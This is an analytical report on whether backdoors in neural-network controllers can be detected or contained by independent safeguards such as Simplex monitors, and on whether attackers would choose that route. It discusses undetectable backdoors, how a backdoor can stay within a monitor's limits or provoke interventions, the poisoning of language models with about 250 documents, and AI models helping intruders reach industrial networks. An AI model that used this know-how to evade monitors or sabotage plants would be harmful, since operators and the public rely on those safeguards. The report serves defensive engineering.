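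TrojAI's detectors often did well on the kind of network they had been tuned for and worse on others. Training settings such as the learning rate could also affect the result. In one test, researchers took four detectors that had perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models and ran them on 12 models chosen so that any backdoor worked less than 95% of the time. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that an attacker could avoid detection by accepting a less reliable backdoor.

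Clean networks can also cause false alarms. A network may learn from ordinary training data to identify cows by the grass around them, and a detector can flag this shortcut as a backdoor. For a controller, such an alarm may still be useful, since an accidental trigger can cause the same crash as a planted one.

An operator who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved problem. The operator would therefore do better to replace the controller than to repair it.

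### The limits of detection

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) argue in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that no defence will catch every backdoor, because an attacker who knows how a detector works can design around it. They compare the problem to malicious code in ordinary software, which no program can reliably find and remove either. They suggest that suppliers instead provide a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed training correctly. Such a proof would expose a supplier who altered the network after training, but not an attacker who had already poisoned the agreed data.

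Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal, even if the tester has the original network to compare it with. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, such as that nobody can forge a secure digital signature. For certain types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read every weight and all the training data.

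This rules out a universal backdoor scanner, but the result covers only backdoors built with these special constructions. TrojAI's detectors caught many simpler ones. Reese and colleagues list cryptographic backdoors among the problems that still need work.

The result also limits verification. Suppose no feasible computation can distinguish an honest controller from its backdoored version, and the backdoor can break the safety requirement. A sound verification tool must reject the backdoored version. It must then reject the honest controller too, because accepting it would distinguish the two. A buyer who accepts only controllers with a completed proof would still be protected, but would have to reject some honest ones.

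A safeguard can contain even an undetectable backdoor, because it can work without anyone knowing whether the network has one. Once the stable plant in the earlier example is between −5 and 5, it stays there under any permitted command, so proving those limits does not require analyzing the network.

An unstable plant lacks this natural protection, but a run-time monitor can protect it. The engineer then has to verify the monitor instead of the network.

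### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from a blind trial on complete control loops. One team would train many controllers and put backdoors into some of them. Other teams would test, search and verify the controllers without knowing which had backdoors. The organisers would then publish how many backdoors each method missed, how many controllers without backdoors it rejected and how much computing it used.

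Much of what such a trial needs already exists. TrojAI kept its test networks secret from the teams that built detectors. The 2025 verification competition included problems with hidden violations, so any tool that reported a proof for one of them was wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, which has a category for neural networks in control loops. ARCH-COMP's organisers could add backdoored controllers to that category.

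The trial should include unreliable backdoors, backdoors triggered by a state of the plant, and backdoors designed by people who know the detection methods. The teams should check each controller on the computer that will run it, and the trial should finish on a real plant to test whether the model's margin for error was wide enough. The number of inputs should increase from a handful to a full camera image. If verification rejected every dangerous controller, and accepted most honest controllers with six inputs but almost none with twenty, operators would know where they could rely on a proof and where they would need a monitor regardless of the test results.

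## Can independent safeguards contain a backdoored controller?

An independent safeguard can contain an undetected backdoor, but only if its sensors and plant model are accurate and the attacker cannot also tamper with the safeguard.

### The Simplex arrangement

Simplex, which Sha helped to develop, combines a trusted monitor with a trusted backup. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the neural network.

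In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor predicts one step ahead and sends the backup's command whenever the proposed command would take the plant out of the safe set.

The unstable scooter from the earlier example, $x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k)$ with $u$ between −1 and 1, cannot recover once its error passes 5. Suppose an engineer sets the limit at 4 to leave a margin. The monitor then allows a command $u$ only if

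$$|1.2\,x + u| \le 4.$$

The backup is the normal controller, $u = -0.7x$, which reaches its maximum push of 1 when the scooter's error $x$ is above about 1.43. If a trigger reverses the feedback at $x = 1$, the error grows to 1.9 and then 3.28. The monitor allows both steps because the error stays within the limit of 4. The next triggered command would increase the error to $1.2 \times 3.28 + 1 = 4.94$, so the monitor rejects it, and the backup acts instead, reducing the error to $1.2 \times 3.28 - 1 = 2.94$.

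The guarantee requires that the backup can keep the scooter within 4 from every state the monitor might leave it in. There are two cases:

- If the error is no more than 1.43, the backup halves it.
- If the error is between 1.43 and 4, the backup pushes inwards at full strength. The next error is $1.2|x| - 1$, which is at most $1.2 \times 4 - 1 = 3.8$.

A scooter that starts within 4 therefore stays there whatever the neural controller does. The margin between 4 and 5 also allows for disturbances. If a gust adds 0.2 outwards at every step, the backup can barely hold the scooter at 4, provided the monitor includes the gust in its predictions.

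The engineer also has to decide when the neural controller gets control back. If the backup acts only on steps where the monitor rejects a command, a lasting trigger keeps pushing the scooter out again, and its error moves between about 2 and 4. Alternatively, the backup can keep control until someone has investigated, which Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design. This suits a suspected backdoor better, but a false alarm also takes the neural controller out of service.

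### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter adjusts an unsafe command instead of replacing it. In the example, it sends the permitted command closest to $u_{\text{des}}$, the one the neural controller asked for:

$$\min_{-1 \le u \le 1} (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |1.2\,x + u| \le 4.$$

At $x = 3.28$, the filter reduces the outward push from 1 to 0.06, which takes the scooter to exactly 4. On the next step, the filter sends −0.8, which holds the scooter there. The table compares each design's error while the trigger lasts.

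| Step | No safeguard | Backup acts only when needed | Backup keeps control | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 4.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 6.92 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 9.31 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 12.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 | 4.00 |

Filters are popular because they avoid sudden switches between controllers, which can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. But a filter that gives a controller without a backdoor as much freedom as possible gives an attacker the same freedom. In the example, the backdoor can hold the scooter at the limit for as long as the trigger lasts, and a small error in the filter's model could then push the scooter past the limit.

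Many filters therefore also limit how fast the plant can approach the edge, using a control barrier function. For instance, the filter might let the gap between the error and 4 shrink by no more than half per step:

$$4 - |x(k+1)| \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(4 - |x(k)|\big).$$

The scooter could then move from 1.9 to 2.95 instead of 3.28. It would still creep towards 4, but an operator would have more time to notice.

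A backdoored planner needs a check at a higher level, because a filter on the motor commands may not detect that the destination is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft designs with separate monitors for stability, guidance, route and mission, as well as reference governors, which change the target before it reaches the controller.

### When the backup may be faulty too

The safe set is easy to calculate for the scooter but often impossible to calculate for a complicated machine. Without it, a monitor can simulate what the backup controller would do after the proposed command. The monitor allows the command if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling clear of obstacles.

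Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used this idea to avoid having to verify the backup. At each step, their system works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup adds a series of further commands that should bring the machine to lasting safety.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and sends its first command.
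4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor sends the next command from the last plan it stored.

In one design, a monitor provably keeps the machine safe whatever its two controllers do, provided that the monitor is correct and has a safe plan at the start. The guarantee would hold even if both controllers had backdoors. An attacker could still stop the machine from doing its job, for example by making every new plan unsafe.

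The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that start around a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks built to prevent collisions between two aircraft, and the researchers expected them to make mistakes in larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, no two aircraft came closer than 1,602 feet.

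Two of the 15 aircraft collided without the monitor. With it, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart and flew around one another in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The monitor can also interfere less than a conventional safeguard. The networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, which took long detours, while the monitor let them pass at 1,600 feet.

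Mehmood and colleagues tested faulty controllers, not backdoored ones, but the proof covers both. A separation only six inches above the limit shows how closely the system relied on its predictions. Those predictions came from the same aircraft model as the simulated flights, so real aircraft would need a larger margin.

Computing time could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, checking a 60-second plan for each of 15 aircraft, one at a time, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. A working version would need faster or parallel computers, or it would often have to use stored plans.

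### Retraining the controller after an intervention

A safeguard can also help correct the neural controller. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues let a backup controller take over when the network proposes a dangerous command. While the backup is in control, their system retrains the network with a heavy penalty for such commands. It then returns control to the network.

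One test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The backup brakes as hard as it can, so the monitor needs to know the stopping distance. At speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$, the rover has to stay at least

$$d_{\text{safe}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \epsilon$$

from the nearest obstacle, where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the gap it should leave after stopping and $\epsilon$ allows for blind spots between its sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, so the monitor intervenes if a command would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle.

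The backup had to act in 456 of 10,000 runs. The researchers then tested the network without the safeguard from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 of these runs. After retraining, it did so in 8, and it reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865.

Nobody has shown that retraining the network would remove a backdoor. Retraining might penalise the triggered behaviour, but only in situations where the monitor intervenes. Phan and colleagues' system can also return control to the network after a short simulation in which the network gives no dangerous command. If the trigger is an object in front of a camera, the simulation would probably not include it. The monitor would still protect the rover after the network regained control, but the attacker could disrupt the rover's operation again.

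### A safeguard already in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters shows that run-time assurance works outside the laboratory. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

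In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) activated around the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

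The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground. The F-35 received it in 2019.

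This is strong evidence that a simple safeguard can override a bad command in time, but none of these pilots was trying to defeat it. The safeguard's requirements also put avoiding harm and interference ahead of preventing collisions, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. A neural controller that might have a backdoor should not be able to do either.

Auto GCAS also stops intervening if one of the subsystems it depends on fails. This makes sense with an alert pilot on board, because a recovery based on false data could itself cause a crash. With a backdoored controller, however, switching off the safeguard would leave the attacker in control, so a sensor failure should instead trigger a safe stop or a switch to another trusted controller, if the plant allows it.

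### What the monitor has to know

A monitor needs accurate measurements. If the scooter's sensor reads 1 too low, the monitor receives a reading of 2.5 when the true error is 3.5. It calculates that a full outward push would take the scooter to 4, so it allows the push. The push actually takes the scooter to 5.2, where it can no longer recover. With a margin of 1, this monitor can tolerate a constant sensor error of only about 0.8.

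The model of the plant has to be correct too. If errors grow by 35% per step instead of 20%, the point of no return is 2.86, not 5. The backup would then take the scooter from 4 to 4.4 instead of the 3.8 the monitor predicted. Engineers can protect against this by checking each command against every plausible model of the plant instead of just one. In another test, Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots, and calculating all the positions the robots might reach under small disturbances took only about 2 milliseconds.

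The monitor must also act promptly. If it lets one bad command through before it responds, a full push from 4 takes the scooter to 5.8. To allow for a one-step delay, the engineer would have to lower the limit to 3.33, so that a full push from there ends at 5.

Some machines also lack a good state to fall back to. A car can usually pull over, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low. In Phan and colleagues' simulation of an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes, the backup can only switch off the pump. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to act well before blood sugar becomes too low.

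A monitor that relies on cameras may itself need a neural network. Zheng and colleagues propose a design for machines that use large AI models, in which the models help describe the surroundings and suggest plans but do not control the machine directly. Other software checks their output, and a Simplex monitor can switch to a verified controller. Perception networks would also report "unknown" when uncertain, so the rest of the system can be more cautious.

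The proposal for independent safeguards is a research agenda and does not include a test of the complete system. Having a perception network output its uncertainty should help with unintentional errors, but a backdoored network could classify an occupied road as empty with high confidence. Researchers have also put backdoors into learned monitors in laboratory experiments, so a separate sensor with simple, verified software is safer than a learned monitor wherever it can measure the hazard.

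### Harm that stays within the limits

A monitor allows any command that meets its conditions, so a limit on each inverter's power would not have stopped the oscillation in the five-inverter test.

The artificial pancreas has a similar gap. Its monitor prevents low blood sugar, so if a backdoor made the controller withhold insulin, the patient's blood sugar could become dangerously high without the monitor intervening. Even if the monitor detected the problem, switching to the backup would not help, because the backup gives no insulin. The patient would need a separate alarm and another way to get insulin.

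Safe interventions can also be disruptive. If a factory takes two days to restart after an emergency stop, a trigger that appears once a week would make it lose more than a quarter of its production, even if the safeguard worked every time. A service that cannot stop, such as a town's water supply, needs a backup that can keep it running, perhaps at reduced output.

Frequent interventions can also lead people to disable the safeguard. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers therefore tried to make Auto GCAS act only after an alert pilot would have done so. A backdoor that repeatedly provokes interventions could make a working monitor look faulty, so operators should investigate what the neural controller commanded before they relax the monitor's limits.

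### Keeping the safeguard independent

A backup controller from another supplier can still fail together with the main controller if they share a sensor or if one software update reaches both. The table lists common connections that an attacker could exploit.

| What the two share | How one attack could defeat both | A better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or perception network | A false reading misleads the controller and the monitor | A separate sensor that measures the hazard directly |
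| Computer | Malware stops or alters the monitor | Separate hardware for the monitor |
| Supplier | The supplier tampers with both products | A monitor from another company |
| Update system | One update changes both | Separate approval, and a physical lock on changes |
| Model of the plant | The same wrong model misleads both | Limits based on independent measurements |

Complete independence is rarely possible because the controller and its backup often use the same actuator. If the valve they share sticks, neither can close it. A shutdown system with its own valve gives better protection, but it costs more and needs its own maintenance.

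Attackers have already targeted safety systems. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware, now called Triton, that could reprogram the plant's Triconex controllers. These controllers were designed to shut equipment down before conditions became dangerous. The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down. The US Department of Justice later charged a Russian government employee and said the intrusion had caused two emergency shutdowns.

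The attack did not involve a neural network, and there is no public evidence that it caused an explosion or a toxic release. The redundant design worked that time, although the plant lost production during the shutdowns. The intruders had reached the safety controllers through an engineering workstation, and a physical key switch that should have blocked reprogramming was in the wrong position. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a safeguard that was designed to be separate.

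Triton also shows that an attacker could disable or weaken the safety system before triggering the backdoor.

### Whether a person can act in time

Plant operators often count on a person as the last safeguard. Suppose that person needs two seconds to notice a bad command and take over. If a trigger makes the controller push the scooter outward from its target at full force, the person can recover it after three steps but not after four, so they would succeed only if each step lasted at least 0.67 seconds. Many robots choose a new command at least ten times per second, so 20 bad commands could go through before the person takes over.

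In the F-16 incident, the aircraft descended at an average of at least 900 feet per second. With a two-second delay, it would have fallen at least another 1,800 feet. The instructor recognised the danger before the automatic recovery began, but could only shout over the radio.

In a slow plant, such as the simulated warehouse, a person has time to act but needs reliable information. An hour to respond may not help if the person's screen shows data from the same compromised system.

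A drill should run from the start of the fault until staff regain control of the plant. Timing only how quickly someone presses a button after an alarm would leave out the time needed to notice and understand the problem.

### What authorities ask for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends several of these safeguards for operational technology. It advises operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before they return to conventional control, and to include AI failures in their emergency procedures, with instructions for bypassing the system.

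The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a person in the loop, partly for safety and partly because of delays in AI systems. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can step in. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

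The guidance is voluntary. Its advice on human involvement suits slow processes best, because a person cannot approve every command in a loop that runs ten times per second. For a fast process, operators would also need an automatic safeguard, or would have to keep AI out of direct control.

Technical standards still lag behind the technology. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no binding requirements.

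For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety risks from AI that gives inadequate outputs or contains errors. Carmakers have to deal with deliberate attacks through separate cybersecurity work, such as that in ISO/SAE 21434. A backdoor falls under both, so the safety and security teams need to examine it together. Unmanned aircraft have a more specific standard, ASTM F3269, which describes how to build run-time assurance around a complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues regard it as a step towards certification.

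The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. It also requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained models, two of the main ways to insert a backdoor. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

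These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically qualify if its failure would not endanger health or safety. A network that reduces a waterworks' electricity use could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The operator would have a much weaker case for exempting it from those rules if a bad command could endanger people. A backdoor makes this harder to judge, because the most dangerous command may be one the network has never issued in a test.

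The amendment removes machinery, including factory robots, from the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation. Cars were already under separate vehicle-approval law, so the 2028 date does not directly set a deadline for carmakers or robot manufacturers to contain a backdoored controller.

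## Would an attacker choose this route?

Nobody has publicly reported a backdoor in a neural controller that was in service. In 2025 and 2026, attackers shut down a turbine, cut water pressure and destroyed industrial compressors without using one.

There is no sign that an attacker has used this route, but that is only weak evidence that attackers would avoid it. Few plants let a neural network control equipment directly, so attackers have had few chances to use a backdoor. Investigators might also mistake a triggered backdoor for an accident, so the public record would probably look much the same if a few attacks had happened. If investigators recognised only one such attack in ten, for example, they would have a 59% chance of missing five in a row.

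### Easier attacks still work

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies link to Iran has disrupted PLCs in local government, water and energy, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers could reach these controllers directly over the internet. A few victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. An earlier campaign, begun in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices.

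In late July 2026, attackers targeted small water utilities. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, with effects including lost pressure and flooding, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* puts the number of affected states at more than a dozen. In Minnesota, a coordinated attack on more than 30 municipal systems took one treatment plant offline for a few hours. US agencies have not publicly blamed a particular country for the July attacks. They mainly advised utilities to take controllers off the public internet and change default passwords.

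In the same month, a cyberattack shut down a small British gas-fired generator for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's power supply. A government source called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", according to BusinessToday's *Landmark hit*.

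Some attackers do invest in new methods. On 29 December 2025, an attack shut down a steam turbine at a Polish plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says the attackers got in by a method not seen in any previously known incident. The investigators needed more than three months to analyse it.

In one of the American cases, the attack had nearly the effect a backdoor would. The FBI found that attackers had altered a victim's control program so that it kept doing its normal job but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Elsewhere in the campaign, they disabled alarms and shutdown logic, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. An attacker who can rewrite the control program like this has little need for a backdoored network.

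Recorded attacks are probably cruder than attacks overall, because a flooded pumping station is easier to notice than a subtle fault. But they show that simple attacks are still enough to stop a plant, and as long as that is true, most attackers have no reason to try something harder.

Forecasts of attacks on machine learning have also been too high. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. In the second quarter of 2026, the security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations. Most used phishing, ransomware and conventional malware, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*.

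The number of academic papers on such attacks is a poor guide to how often they happen, because researchers tend to study what they can easily test, while an attacker looks for the way to a result that takes the least effort and expense. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In 89% of them, the researchers tested only neural networks, and in 80% they relied on standard benchmark data.

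### The access a backdoor needs

The published attacks on controllers assume that the attacker has much closer access than they would need to attack a controller exposed to the internet. The table describes that closer access in general terms.

| Attack | Access before the controller is in use | Access when the trigger occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, traffic | Change the training examples | Drive a car nearby |
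| Burbano and colleagues, cruise control | Change the recorded data used for tuning | Drive a car ahead |
| Huang and colleagues, robot | Influence the training | Place a printed patch |
| Guo and colleagues, safe learning | Carry out the training | Move objects nearby |
| Jiang and colleagues, passive version | Interfere with the training | None |
| Younesi and colleagues, shop robot | Add a component during supply or an update | None |
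| *When the World Lies* | Supply the world model | Get the trigger into view |

Most of these attackers would need to be suppliers, contractors or employees, or to have broken into the systems of one. With that much access, they could often change the ordinary software as well. In five of the seven cases, someone would also have to arrange the trigger later, which takes more effort and creates another chance of being caught.

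Grosse and colleagues illustrate the gap between research and practice by describing a company where an attacker can access only 1% of the training data. Most published poisoning attacks need more than that. For example, Huang and colleagues poisoned 5%, and Bai and colleagues poisoned 10%.

Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners is less informative about industrial controllers. Its 271 participants were volunteers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and they worked on many kinds of AI. The researchers also caution that their results are only a first picture of what outsiders can reach, and that the real exposure may be larger.

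A later experiment weakens the objection that attackers cannot poison enough data, because it suggests that they need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, but backdooring it took about the same number of documents, which made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

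Poisoning the training data may be harder for a controller than for a language model. Language models learn from public web pages that anyone can write, whereas a plant's controller usually learns from the plant's own records or from a simulator. An outsider who can publish 250 web pages still cannot add entries to a refinery's logs.

The backdoor in that experiment also had a simple function. It made the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase, so almost any wrong output counted as success. A controller's backdoor has to produce a command that is harmful in the plant's current state. It also has to detect its trigger through noisy sensors, which was difficult for several attacks on Huang and colleagues' robot.

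It is also unclear what would count as a document for a controller. In Younesi and colleagues' training data, each record covers one control step, so 250 records would be 50 seconds of driving, or 0.25% of the total. Nobody has shown whether that would be enough to plant a backdoor, or whether the number needed would stay the same for a larger controller.

The result is more relevant to the large robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Their developers pool demonstrations from many sources and often start from a model already trained on web data. An outsider may be able to contribute to this data, though a backdoor that produces a precise, dangerous movement would still be harder to create than one that produces gibberish.

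### Hidden sabotage in ordinary code

At least two older pieces of malware show that some attackers will pay for sabotage that stays hidden until particular conditions are met. The first to become public was Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it destroyed centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium while the operators' screens showed false readings. Stuxnet spread to many unrelated computers, but its destructive code ran only where it found the equipment its makers were targeting. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility.

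The other, fast16, is older still. The security company SentinelOne revealed it in April 2026 and dated it to 2005, according to The Hacker News (2026). It altered the results of software that engineers use to simulate physical processes, and did not interfere with any machinery.

Its trigger was a physical condition inside the simulation. Help Net Security explains that Symantec researchers found three mechanisms for corrupting the calculations. One acted only on simulated explosions or compressions in which the material became as dense as uranium or plutonium compressed in a nuclear weapon. Another affected a calculation used only for high explosives. An engineer who checked the software on an ordinary problem would probably have found nothing wrong.

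Engineers who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on another computer. The fast16 malware was also designed to defeat this check. It could spread to other computers on the same network, creating a deliberate common-cause failure in which the second calculation could contain the same error. SecurityWeek describes this as a way to keep the sabotage from being discovered.

Nobody has publicly shown what damage fast16 did. Its developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software, which Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) takes as a sign that they used fast16 in practice. The public did not learn of fast16 for about two decades, which is another reason not to assume that controllers have no backdoors just because none are known.

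Stuxnet and fast16 show that some attackers will go to this much trouble. Their makers understood the physical process, accepted a long wait and restricted the sabotage to a narrow set of conditions. However, they did this with conventional code, so wanting to carry out hidden sabotage is not by itself a reason to use a backdoored network.

A backdoor is better hidden in a network than in code if the victim inspects code carefully but accepts a network's weights after a few tests, or if the attacker can influence the training data but not the code. Neither situation would have helped the makers of Stuxnet or fast16 much, because their targets did not depend on neural networks. Both situations will become more common if plants start using learned controllers.

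### Is AI supplying the missing expertise?

An intruder who breaks into a plant's network still needs to know how to damage the plant. At an Israeli food producer in 2026, someone who understood refrigeration destroyed a cooling system's compressors by changing its settings. The engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. By contrast, malware called ZionSiphon, aimed at Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a programming error. The code meant to change the plant's settings was also unfinished.

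Kaspersky ICS CERT describes many recent attempts to attack industrial systems as "either timid, lazy, or clumsy". It expects AI to soon make up for much of the skill these attackers lack, partly because industrial companies now use public models for their own engineering problems. A few recent cases are consistent with this forecast.

An intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in attacks on Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. At the water utility in Monterrey, the intruder was looking for data to steal, and tried to reach the industrial equipment only after Claude identified a gateway to it and explained why the gateway was valuable. The attempt failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw what lay behind the gateway.

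The consultancy Booz Allen later tested newer models in a laboratory that imitated a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met all the objectives in eight scenarios. In one run, a model went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, took control and moved it.

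According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, these AI models received no engineering documents, only the boundaries of the networks they could explore. They identified one device as critical to safety without being told. Mostly they did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster.

The tests are good evidence that AI can shorten an attack, but weaker evidence about damage. People approved every physical action in advance, and moving a robot arm requires less knowledge of the process than ruining a batch of chemicals. Some defences also worked for a while. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting kept a motor from starting remotely. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

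Attackers outside the laboratory have started using AI against industrial controllers. In August 2026, the NSA and other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to scout Siemens controllers and develop ways to attack them. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, the agencies said this greatly reduced the expertise and time required. The agencies were describing preparation for an attack, and as of October, nobody had publicly attributed the damage at the US water utilities or the British power plant to AI.

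All of this helps a direct intruder at least as much as someone who plants a backdoor. Both need to know which command would be harmful, and they may be able to find out from AI. A direct intruder can also learn from mistakes, whereas a backdoor may have to work the first time. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model changed the wrong version of an operator's display, detected that nothing had happened and tried again successfully.

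AI could eventually make backdoors more attractive by helping defenders close the easier routes. In Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, researchers at a US national laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water-treatment plant, which saved them a great deal of time. Operators could use such tests to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. But the poorest utilities may not have the staff to act on the results. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that many of the about 152,000 public water systems in the United States lack basic defences.

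### Who would prefer a backdoor

A simple model shows how an attacker's motives affect the choice. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack works, $V$ the value of success to the attacker, $q$ the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, $L$ the loss from being identified and $C$ the cost of the attack. The expected benefit is

$$U = pV - qL - C.$$

Suppose success is worth 10. A direct attack works half the time, costs 0.1 and leads to identification 80% of the time. A backdoor works 30% of the time, costs 1 and leads to identification 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they make the backdoor more expensive and less reliable, as the sceptics say it is.

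| If the victim identifies the attacker | Direct attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gains 2 from publicity | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| The attacker loses 2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| The attacker loses 6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The backdoor becomes the better choice once the attacker would lose more than about 4.8, or roughly half the value of success, by being identified. Better security can also favor the backdoor. If operators fix their passwords and the chance of a successful direct attack falls from 50% to 20%, an attacker who would lose 2 by being identified gets 0.3 from a direct attack and 1.6 from a backdoor.

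Groups that want publicity (first row) have little use for a dormant backdoor, because a demonstration fails if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault. Mondaq notes that two hacking groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the attack in Minnesota. Experts quoted by BusinessToday interpret the British attack mainly as a demonstration that Iranian hackers could reach the country's infrastructure. Criminals who want a ransom also have little use for a dormant backdoor, since they want to be paid soon and have to tell the victim about the attack.

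A state that wants to sabotage a rival in peacetime has the strongest reason to value deniability. If the victim can prove who did it, the state may face sanctions or retaliation. An apparent accident avoids that, and a series of them could make the victim lose confidence in its equipment. The makers of fast16 seem to have wanted something similar, because engineers who received wrong results had no sign that anyone had interfered.

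A state preparing for a possible war might put more value on being able to delay an attack, because it would want the means to disrupt an enemy's infrastructure ready in advance, though it might never use them. But the longer it waits, the more likely the operator is to have replaced the model. If the chance of replacement is 30% each year, a backdoor has only a 34% chance of still being there after three years, unless the attacker also controls the updates.

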